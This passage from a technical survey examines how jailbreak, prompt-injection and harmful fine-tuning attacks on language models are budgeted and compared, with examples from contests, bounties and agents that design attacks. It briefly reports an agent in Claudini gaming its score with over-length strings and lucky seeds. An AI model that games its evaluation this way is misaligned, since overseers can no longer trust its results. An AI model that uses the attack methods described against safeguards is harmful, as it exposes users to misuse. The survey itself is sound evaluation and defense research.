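| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise won both comparisons on the first seed and lost both on each of the others. The means don't show which is better. BECON leads by 6.8 points with 20 passes, but RepNoise's scores vary so much that its mean has a standard error of about 8.6 points. At the other setting, RepNoise leads by less than one point, with a standard error of almost 12.

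The extra seeds were also run only in the two settings where BECON had lost. Its wins elsewhere in the open-weight comparison still come from one seed, and some of those could reverse too. A fair check would use the same number of seeds for every comparison, whichever method won the first time.

The right way to summarize the three scores depends on who controls the seed. An attacker can repeat the attack with several seeds and keep the most harmful model. If the variation came entirely from the attack, the comparison should use the highest score in each row, and BECON would be better at both settings, with 27.47 against 44.35 and 34.33 against 46.21. A developer can likewise train several copies of the defended model and release the one that resists best. If the variation came entirely from the defense, RepNoise's first seed might be a real success that a developer could reproduce by releasing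 that copy. The developer would first have to test the copy against new attacks, since it might have resisted the old one by chance.

Separating these cases requires varying the two seeds independently, as Brugere and colleagues did when they crossed three seeds of the attack with three of the defense. Combining that design with a full search of forty trials for each of the nine pairs would take 360 attack runs per defense. An evaluator could instead search once on each of the three copies of the defense, which takes 120 runs, and then rerun the few most harmful settings with new attack seeds. Searching on only one copy would take even fewer runs, but the best attack on that copy may not be the best on the others.

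## Counting attack budgets in compute, queries and money

Giving two methods forty trials each is fair only if a trial uses about the same resources for both. Fine-tuning attacks roughly meet this condition, because an evaluator can count their training steps. Jailbreak attacks have no natural common unit. One attack sends a few fixed templates, another has a language model rewrite the request a hundred times, and a third runs thousands of computations on the attacker's own hardware before it first queries the target. Researchers have counted arithmetic operations, calls to the target and tokens, and the choice of unit can change which attack or model ranks higher.

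### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

Because ASR counts goals, not attempts, a harmful request that fails 391 times and succeeds once still counts as broken. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings a model uses to generate answers, reported an ASR of 89% for that attack and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew eight answers at each of 49 settings and kept the best of the 392, while GCG ran for 500 steps and then drew one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A more equal comparison would have scored GCG by the best of 392 suffixes produced during its run.

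Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack, sending it 160 published requests unchanged, 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also keeping the best of about 50 attempts, and the strongest method reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using dating apps), so the 83% is poor evidence that the model is dangerous, but it does show that repetition alone can produce most of a reported success rate.

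A reader can't correct for the number of attempts afterwards, because attacks with the same first-attempt ASR can have very different success rates after many attempts. Suppose that 5% of first attempts succeed. If every request has a 5% chance of being broken on each attempt, 100 attempts per request break 99% of requests. If half the requests have a 9.9% chance and the other half 0.1%, 100 attempts break only 55%.

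A fair comparison needs the same scoring method as well as the same budget. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scoring methods to identical outputs, and in one comparison the choice of method changed which model looked more robust.

### Compute

*Risk Under Pressure* compares three kinds of attack by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a computer performs. A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient adds about twice that many.

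The template attack, JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight fixed forms at each step. The refinement attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request after reading the target's last reply. The gradient attack is GCG with 128 candidates per step. Let N, J and A be the numbers of parameters in the target, the judge and PAIR's rewriting model. The target's answer has g tokens, the judge reads j, the rewriting model handles a, and the prompt that GCG optimizes has s. One step then costs

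template: 2Ng + 2Jj

refinement: 2Ng + 2Jj + 2Aa

gradient: 131 × 2Ns + 2Ng + 2Jj

The 131 stands for the 128 candidates plus an allowance of three for the gradient.

For a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, and lengths in the middle of the paper's stated ranges (g = 250, j = 2,000 and s = 100), the answer requires 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 250 = 4 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. The judge requires 32 TFLOPs and GCG's search about 210. A template step therefore uses about 36 TFLOPs and a gradient step about 246.

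The paper's own results don't agree with this estimate. For an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, its table lists the compute needed to break half the requests as 9.2 TFLOPs for the template attack and 59.3 for the gradient attack. Each total should be at least the compute for one step, but is only about a quarter of it. Even with the shortest stated lengths, one step would take 32 TFLOPs for the template attack and 199 for the gradient attack. The judge's input looks overstated, because the judge receives at most 2,500 characters of request and answer besides its instructions, but a gradient step would take well over 59.3 TFLOPs even without a judge. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an attack needs in absolute terms. Comparisons within it may still hold, since both figures are too low by about the same factor.

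Those comparisons come from a risk-compute curve. The researchers ran each attack for up to ten steps per request, stopping at the first success. For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the share of requests broken (the risk) against the average compute spent per request. Their main summary figure, compute to 50% risk, is the average compute at the first limit where at least half the requests have fallen:

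C₅₀ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

Here λ is the limit, C(λ) the average compute and R(λ) the risk. The average includes requests on which the attack failed, so it understates the compute used per success. If an attack has used an average of 40 TFLOPs per request when it has succeeded on exactly half of them, it has used 80 TFLOPs per success. The units of the paper's second summary, average efficiency, are inconsistent because the formula gives an average risk but the table lists risk per TFLOP.

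The most striking comparison, on the standard HarmBench set of harmful requests, is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training.

| Attack | Change in compute to 50% risk after safety training | ASR after ten steps, before | ASR after ten steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 43% higher | 98% | 75% |
| Template | 16% higher | 86% | 83% |
| Gradient | Lower: 50% risk was out of reach in ten steps before training, but not after | 36% | 67% |

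Safety training increased the budget the refinement attack needed and reduced the budget the gradient attack, GCG, needed. The paper attributes this to the training data, which contained adversarial prompts in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. An evaluator who ran only the refinement attack would have reported a clear improvement. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, although the two benchmarks share some requests. GCG ran for only ten steps, which is very short for this attack, so a longer run might break the original model too.

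The ASR columns show this reversal without any measure of compute. The curve is more informative for the refinement attack, where the original model was more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained model became more robust only at larger ones.

Measuring attack budgets in compute can also make a large model look robust merely because it takes more compute to run. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. By the paper's formulas and stated lengths, a single GCG step takes almost five times as much compute on the larger model, so part of the increase does not reflect resistance to the attack. The paper removes this effect by dividing compute by the number of parameters when it compares models.

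### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) favors counting calls to the target model over counting FLOPs. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, evaluators can observe them directly, and providers limit them and monitor them for abuse. The FLOPs of a closed model are usually unknown. The paper's protocol, Fair-ASR, gives each attack up to B answers per request and stops at the first success. Refusals, blocked answers and each answer in a batch all count toward B. ASR@B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. The protocol records calls to the attacker's own model separately.

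He and colleagues tested eleven attacks: three sets of handwritten templates, Best-of-N, and seven that use a language model to write prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at a hundred. TAP's early lead amounts to 34 of the 200 requests and Best-of-N's later one to nine, so the later lead is less certain. The same crossing appears in the average over five target models on JailbreakBench:

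| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The average conceals differences between targets. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP was still far ahead at a hundred calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, needs the fewest target calls but makes many calls to the attacker's own model beforehand. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, it needed a budget of one target call and an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. An attacker who fears losing an account would choose ReNeLLM, while one whose own model is slow might prefer PAIR. ReNeLLM also checks each rewrite with a third model,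 and neither count includes those checks.

Fair-ASR runs all targets with randomness switched off, so sending the same prompt twice should give the same answer. This rules out the simplest attack, plain repetition, which worked for Chouldechova and colleagues. A real chat service, however, may well leave randomness on.

### How success grows with effort

A success rate at one budget is a single point on a curve, and several groups have looked for the curve's general shape. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, ran four types of attack on a shared FLOPs scale and fitted a saturating exponential to each. In its simplest form, this is

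S(C) = Sₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−C/k))

where C is the compute spent, Sₘₐₓ is the level at which success flattens out and k sets how fast it gets there. The attack reaches half of Sₘₐₓ when C is about 0.7k. An attack with a small k and a low ceiling wins at small budgets and loses at large ones to an attack with a large k and a high ceiling.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks which rewrite prompts tend to use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones, and that misinformation is typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. On a single model, *Risk Under Pressure* measured a roughly fivefold difference in cost between categories of harm. Two studies with equal budgets can therefore produce different results because one tests more easy requests.

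*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the success rate of repeated sampling follows a power law in the number of samples, which makes it possible to forecast results at larger budgets. Differences in difficulty between requests can explain such slow growth. If all requests had the same chance p per attempt, the share still unbroken after n attempts would shrink exponentially, as (1 − p)ⁿ. In the earlier example with two kinds of request, 100 attempts break the easy half, but even 1,000 attempts bring the total only to 82%. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding an adversarial prompt can change the growth from polynomial to exponential. A forecast from one attack therefore may not apply to another, even on the same model. A fitted ceiling likewise applies only to one attack at one group of settings, and a better attack may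 exceed it.

### The same budget spent well or badly

Two attackers with the same compute can divide it differently between optimizing the prompt and sampling answers from the target. Beyer and colleagues found that one optimization step took 35 times as much compute as sampling one more answer for PAIR, 92 times as much for GCG and 392 times as much for a version of GCG that uses reinforcement learning. Standard GCG uses less than 0.01% of its compute to sample its single answer at the end. Moving some compute from optimization to sampling raised the attack success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs.

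The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. After 250 steps of GCG, sampling one answer per request gave an attack success rate of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

The best way to split an attack budget between variations of a request and repeated answers to each variation depends on the budget's unit. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) works out this split for Best-of-N. If every answer uses the same amount of the budget, the attacker should draw one answer from each variation. If the budget is in compute, a second answer to the same variation uses less of it than the first because the target has already processed the prompt. When processing a prompt takes as much compute as generating an answer, the best number under the paper's fitted model is about four answers per variation.

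Attack budgets can rank differently when counted in tokens rather than calls. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) studies an attack that surrounds a 100-token request with harmless text. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the attack worked best with 1,000 tokens of extra text, which allows nine attempts. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, it worked best with 10,000, which allows only about five. The second attack therefore makes fewer calls, although its token budget is five times as large.

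Matching compute can still favour one attack if the budget is set by how much that attack used before it succeeded. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) measured the FLOPs its own attack used on each request, up to the first success, and gave rival attacks as many attempts as would fit in that amount. Suppose two identical attacks each succeed on 10% of attempts. If the first continues until it succeeds and the second gets the same number of attempts, the first succeeds on every request and the second on only 1/(2 − 0.1), or 53%, because the second fails whenever it needs more attempts than the first did. Fixing the limit before either attack starts avoids this problem.

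### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Gradient searches, helper models and judges on one scale | Rate limits and account bans; closed models, whose size is unknown |
| Target calls | Exposure to the provider | Prompt length, helper models, and work done on other models |
| Tokens | Long prompts and long answers | The size of the model that processes them |
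| Dollars | What a particular attacker pays today | Price changes, free or stolen access, and unpaid labour |
| Person-hours | Design and debugging | Differences in skill, and computation that runs unattended |

A count of calls to the target model misses the work an attacker does on other models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG suffixes optimized on the small Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-8B. A count of calls to Qwen3-8B would include sending those suffixes but not the search that found them.

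The same paper argues that FLOPs convert to money or energy by a fixed factor, so rankings by FLOPs also hold for money and energy. That is true if all computation runs on the same hardware at the same price. An attacker on a hosted service pays the provider's rate for the target and a different rate for their own model, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can cost very different amounts.

When an attack targets a small model, labor may cost far more than computation. At GCG's published settings of 500 steps and 512 candidates, one run against an 8-billion-parameter model with a 100-token prompt takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. On a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (invented figures), the run takes 69 minutes and costs about $2.30. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends an eight-hour day adjusting the attack, that labor costs as much as 350 runs.

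### Equal budgets with unequal tuning

None of these protocols counts that engineer's day. They equalize the attack budget but not the tuning budget.

Handwritten templates show the problem most clearly. In the Fair-ASR comparison, the eight templates of CodeAttack broke an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests across five models, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks driven by language models reached with a hundred calls. The eight templates of DeepInception broke 24.1%. Someone had to write the good templates and discard the bad ones, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls omits this work. Counting compute leaves the same gap. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the FLOPs of every model an attack uses, but notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs. Developers will probably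 patch such prompts in newer models, the paper replies, but they can't patch weights that people have already downloaded.

An equal number of queries doesn't make up for a poorly designed attack either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B protected by the SAGE defense. Going from one query to a hundred raised one attack's success rate from 4.7% to 67.0% and the other's by three percentage points.

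Default settings matter in the same way. He and colleagues gave each attack one configuration and used it against every target. When they replaced the attacker's model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the similarly sized Mistral-7B, AutoDAN's average ASR on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other six language-model attacks changed by at most 5.1 points. Searching over just these two attacker models would have changed AutoDAN's result substantially. The five-call results have a further weakness because they come from the first five calls of runs set up for a hundred, and an attacker with only five calls might choose other settings.

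*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs every attack as published, because a common budget could force a method to work differently from how its inventors intended, and it reports token use alongside ASR. This reproduces the original papers faithfully, including any differences in how thoroughly their authors tuned each attack.

He and colleagues add their own attack, ReCode, which reached an average ASR of 81% on JailbreakBench with twenty target calls, compared with 57% for ReNeLLM. They built ReCode from components that had done well when they compared the eleven attacks on the same benchmark, whereas ReNeLLM was developed without those results. The 24-point lead is large, but the equal call budget doesn't show how much of it would remain if someone had used the same results to develop ReNeLLM further.

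An evaluator can count at least part of the tuning in the same unit as the attack. Training IHO took roughly 90,000 calls, more than four times the 20,480 that its stated limit allows across the 40 test requests. The 90,000 excludes the runs that Limbach and colleagues used to choose the training settings.

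## Having someone else run the attack

The researchers who propose a defense usually also run the attack on it. They can publish the result if the attack fails, but have to repair the defense, narrow their claim or give up the paper if it succeeds. Even an honest team will tend to stop testing when the defense looks good, because the paper then looks finished.

Publishing habits make this conflict of interest worse. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that an attack paper only has to show that one key assumption fails. A defense paper typically claims that a method withstands every attack the researchers tried, and a later attack can overturn that claim. People who propose a defense therefore have the weakest motive to look for its weaknesses, although Nasr and colleagues note that they are often in the best position to find them. Nasr and colleagues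 advise them to spend some time trying to break the defense by hand.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system that screens prompts for jailbreaks, shows how mild a test can be when developers attack their own defense. Its developers ran two attacks that they called adaptive. One added standard injection phrases to known jailbreaks. The other replaced words with synonyms so that the prompts no longer resembled entries in the system's jailbreak database. More of the reworded prompts got past the database, but the system as a whole caught more of them than of the originals. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the attack targeted only the database. A determined attacker would keep only the rewordings that got past the whole system.

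### The gap between authors' results and other people's

In a second-party evaluation, people other than a defense's authors try to break it. For open-weight models, these evaluations have produced much lower robustness estimates than the authors' own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that defense papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but that the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps in second-party tests.

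The two figures are in different units. *TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. One training step usually processes several examples. Zloczower and colleagues use eight per step in their long attacks, and at that rate 2,000 examples take 250 steps and 10,000 take 1,250. The smaller claims may therefore be consistent with the second-party results, while the largest are still several times too high. Casper also co-wrote *TamperBench*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

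The comparison also combines studies that used different models, data and definitions of failure. TAR allows a more direct comparison because the defense and the unit of measurement stayed the same. Its developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, then reduced this to hundreds after Qi and colleagues tested it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so resistance to 5,000 steps wouldn't necessarily deter an attacker.

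### Independent researchers

An outsider needs a working copy of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues obtained the source code for all thirteen of their targets, either from public releases or by asking. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of AI agents that attack image defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) identified 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. They gave up on most of the others after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a reader without the code has few ways to notice a flawed evaluation.

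Cost is another obstacle. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) noted that outsiders had broken more than 50 image defenses, but predicted that language-model defenses would get less scrutiny because attacks on them are slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defenses later that year, so the prediction was too pessimistic. However, most of that team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which supports the paper's point that many other researchers lack the resources.

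Outsiders are also biased, because they want the attack to succeed. *AutoAdvExBench* observes that the academic community rarely treats breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. This encourages researchers to pick defenses they expect to break, and a failed attack on one defense is even harder to publish than a successful one.

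The absence of a published break is weak evidence that a defense is robust. Suppose a competent outsider could break half of all defenses, outsiders examine one defense in five, and they publish only their successes. Then 44% of the defenses with no published break could still be broken (0.4/0.9). If outsiders examined nine in ten, the figure would be 9%. Outsiders can reduce this bias by choosing their targets in advance and publishing every result, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

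An outsider may also attack a faulty copy of the defense. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that researchers with a new attack can't easily tell whether it is strong or whether they have implemented the defense badly. It is also hard to tell whether a new defense works or whether nobody has tried the right attack yet. Carlini, Rando and their co-authors warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack in their benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original defense. The simplest way to avoid a faulty copy is to attack the version that the defense's developers released, as Hossain and colleagues did with five defended models.

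Giving a defense's authors a chance to reply before publication catches other mistakes. Several developers helped the *AutoAdvExBench* team implement their defenses correctly. In an earlier case, Stanislav Fort found that the attack on his defense had altered inputs by more than the permitted amount. To make such checks, the authors need the attack code and the altered inputs as well as the final score. If they change the defense in response, the result is a new defense, and the attacker should get another turn before anyone calls it robust.

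### Contests and bounties

A contest recruits many attackers at once and gives them a reason to succeed. In the competition that the 2018 paper describes, the organisers ran every submitted attack to produce adversarial images, then tested every submitted defense on all of them. However, because the same images were used against every defense, the procedure did not tailor the attacks to individual defenses.

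Nasr and colleagues used a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text to inject into an agent's data, watched what the agent did and tried again. Twenty-nine scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense, appeared in both the contest and the team's automated search. Together, the contestants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search.

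These figures don't compare equal effort, for several reasons:

- The 100% combines the attempts of everyone who tried a scenario, sometimes hundreds of people, while the search had one run without a fresh start.
- The 75% belongs to the best of three people, selected after the results were known. Contestants also divided their time unevenly between scenarios.
- The contestants did not know whether a defense was present. The search could see the detectors' confidence scores.
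- One query may follow an hour of human thought or a few seconds of computation.
- The scoring rewarded short attacks, with $200 for the shortest on each challenge, so people had reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

The contest is also a poor measure of how much each defense helps. With the PromptGuard filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without the filter. A filter that only blocks text can't make the same attacks work better, so the difference probably comes from who was attacking and what they submitted. The contest's strongest result is that people could break every scenario, because showing this takes only one success per scenario.

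*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest that recorded more about effort. It offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The prizes cost the organisers only about 15 cents per attempt, because most contestants win little or nothing. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so the model looks much safer when judged by the success rate per attempt than by the share of scenarios broken.

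The organisers hid the models' names and randomised which one each person saw first. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. This makes the ranking more credible, although similar numbers of attackers don't guarantee equal skill. One person submitted all 63 attacks in one family, which worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, some models might have looked more robust. Attackers were still finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate when the contest ended, so they had not run out of weaknesses to find.

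In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to attack an email assistant in which both attackers and defenders could adapt. The organisers told contestants which defenses protected the assistant and how they worked, but not details such as the system prompt and exact markers. After 370,724 submissions, they strengthened the defenses and reopened the contest, which brought another 90,916. Across both phases, 839 people took part. The second phase used fewer kinds of task, so its success rate is not directly comparable with that of the first. The defenses can still be compared with each other, and getting past a language-model judge took five to six times as many attempts as getting past the text classifiers.

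Unlike a contest, which ends on a fixed date, a bounty stays open until somebody claims it. An unclaimed bounty is still ambiguous, because the system may be hard to break or few people may have seriously tried. Suppose a break earns $20,000 and a skilled attacker thinks the chance of success is 5%. The expected reward is $1,000, or ten hours of work at $100 an hour. If a serious attempt would take a month, few people will make one for the money. Organisers can make a failure more informative by also paying skilled people for their time and recording how long they spent.

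### AI agents that design the attack

Contests still need people willing to attack every new defense. An AI agent could do this at any time, and *AutoAdvExBench* was an early test of whether agents were good enough. Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images to fool the classifier. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

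Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as exercises. For the 51 implementations taken from real research code, the paper reports nine breaks by the same model in one place and six in another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 but only 13 of the 24 exercises. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

Many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defenses were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses into a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never obtained gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, and the agents never found the right fix when gradients were misleading. In early 2025, an agent's failure to break a defense was therefore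 poor evidence that the defense worked.

A year later, agents were designing attack algorithms better than the published ones. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent received the code and results of 33 existing attacks and a script that scored new ones under a fixed compute limit. It then repeatedly proposed an algorithm, ran it and studied the result. Like GCG, these attacks need full access to the target model's weights.

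The researchers compared the agent-designed attacks with older ones they had tuned automatically, using 100 trials for each of the 25 best. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-designed attacks succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older attack. The agents had developed these attacks on other models.

This is a fairer comparison than most attack papers offer. The older attacks had 2,500 tuning trials between them, while the main agent had 100 experiments. The agent worked on three models in turn and the automatic tuning used only one, which may have helped the agent's attacks carry over to a new model. But by its sixth experiment, while still on the same model as the automatic tuning, the agent had beaten the best tuned result.

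Most of the improvement came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. The agent's best loss was 2.12 when it started with only GCG, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. Late in one run, the agent also cheated by using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its score during development but not on new requests, so someone still has to check what an agent has done.

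### Should an agent's attack be the minimum test?

*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to withstand an attack of this kind, and that robustness claims are not credible otherwise. Cost is a weak objection, because researchers who can afford to train a defense can usually afford to give the attack a real tuning budget in this way. If the compute limit applies to each of the five training targets separately, 100 experiments use about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about $280 of GPU time at the invented prices in the previous section, plus the agent's fees.

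The proposal needs to match the threat model, though. An attack that reads the weights doesn't refute a claim about outsiders who can only send messages to a hosted service. The evidence also concerns general-purpose search algorithms. In the Meta-SecAlign test, the agents succeeded without studying the defense, so the result doesn't show that they can work out how an unfamiliar defense interferes with an attack, as Tramèr and colleagues had to do for k-WTA.

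If the authors run the agent themselves, they still have a conflict of interest. They choose the agent, its instructions and the number of experiments, and they can keep adjusting the defense until it passes. The proposal is therefore more useful for rejecting defenses than for accepting them, because a successful attack counts as evidence against the defense no matter who ran it.

Other automated attacks suit defenses that surround a model or restrict an agent. For example, five prompt-injection defenses had nearly stopped the static attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the automated attack in *AutoDojo* restored some success against all of them except Progent.

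Authors can use such tools to test their own defenses more severely. *RATION* (2026) tests an access-control system for agents with the search method of Nasr and colleagues, using up to 200 agent runs per task. The team also wrote one attack by hand to suit the defense, and it did worse than the benchmark's fixed attacks. The paper suggests that this is because the benchmark's designers had already optimized the fixed attacks against another agent. If the team had relied on its handwritten attack alone, it would have overestimated its defense.

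### Who gains from cheap tuning

If tuning an attack takes little human time, authors can no longer say they lacked the time to do it. But the result then depends on which model runs the attack, and some people have access to better models than others. Kurakin and colleagues measured this dependence by testing the same target models against attackers of different ability. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each target model resisted every attempt.

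| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

An evaluator who had only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was perfectly robust. Checking that the query budgets were equal would not have exposed the problem, because both attackers had 150 queries.

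Even the stronger attacker's figures may overstate the models' robustness. In the main tests, the attackers had a fixed library of strategies from earlier runs. In a separate test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon started with an empty library and added strategies that worked as it moved from one scenario to the next. The share of scenarios that Flash resisted fell from 34% to 5%. When Argon started with an empty library and could not update it, the share was 35%, so almost all of the attacker's gain came from learning during the test.

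Outside researchers can use open-weight attackers, which are good enough for some targets. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 broke 91% of scenarios, compared with 97% for Gemini 4 Argon. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3 broke only about 3%, compared with 13% when Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker. An outsider using Kimi K3 would have missed about three-quarters of the breaks that Google DeepMind found on its most robust model. Google's researchers also ran their Gemini attackers without safety classifiers, which outsiders may not be able to do. A company can also withdraw access, as OpenAI did from Limbach and colleagues.

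Making tuning easier reduces the imbalance caused by lack of time but makes compute and access more important. Large developers can test their own models more thoroughly than anyone else, but they also have a conflict of interest. One remedy is for them to give independent evaluators the same attack models and compute, and to let them publish whatever they find.

After release, the operator of a hosted model can repeat the test whenever a stronger attack model appears, and can train on the attacks it finds. Developers can't repair released weights this way, while attackers can keep switching to better tools. This matters most for defenses that currently hold, since many defenses against harmful fine-tuning already fail against a search of forty trials, which needs no agent.

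## Auditing a paper and reporting a matched evaluation

Readers of a paper have to work out whether the attack and the defense were both tuned fairly, no matter who ran the attack. Researchers in other areas of machine learning face the same problem when they compare a new method with an older one, and some of their tools also work for attacks and defenses.

### Equal tuning outside security

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned three language model designs with the same automatic search. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, beat the two newer designs on two of the three datasets, although published results had favoured the newer ones. They suspected that the inventors of one newer design had already tuned it more, because the extra search improved it much less than it improved the LSTM.

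In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 settings for each of seven generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse design given more tuning could beat a better one.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that a conclusion can depend on which settings a hyperparameter search includes. When they tuned only its learning rate, the training algorithm Adam did worse than simpler algorithms, but it did about as well when they also tuned a second setting. Statistical tests didn't prevent the mistaken conclusion that Adam was worse, because they measure noise within a search, not the effect of leaving a setting out.

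The problem is still common. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that 46 of 64 papers on variants of LoRA had used a single fixed learning rate. When the researchers tuned nine variants and the original, all ten reached peak results within 1–2% of each other. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined training algorithms reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. Tuning AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested.

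The method that got less tuning was often the older one, as with the LSTM and AdamW, while in a defense paper it is usually the attack. The consequences can be worse in security, because a poorly tuned attack can make a useless defense look nearly perfect, whereas a poorly tuned baseline makes a new training algorithm look faster than it is.

### The expected best result after n trials

The best result of a search depends on the number of trials, so it means little on its own. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommends using the trials already run to calculate and report the expected best result after one trial, two trials and so on.

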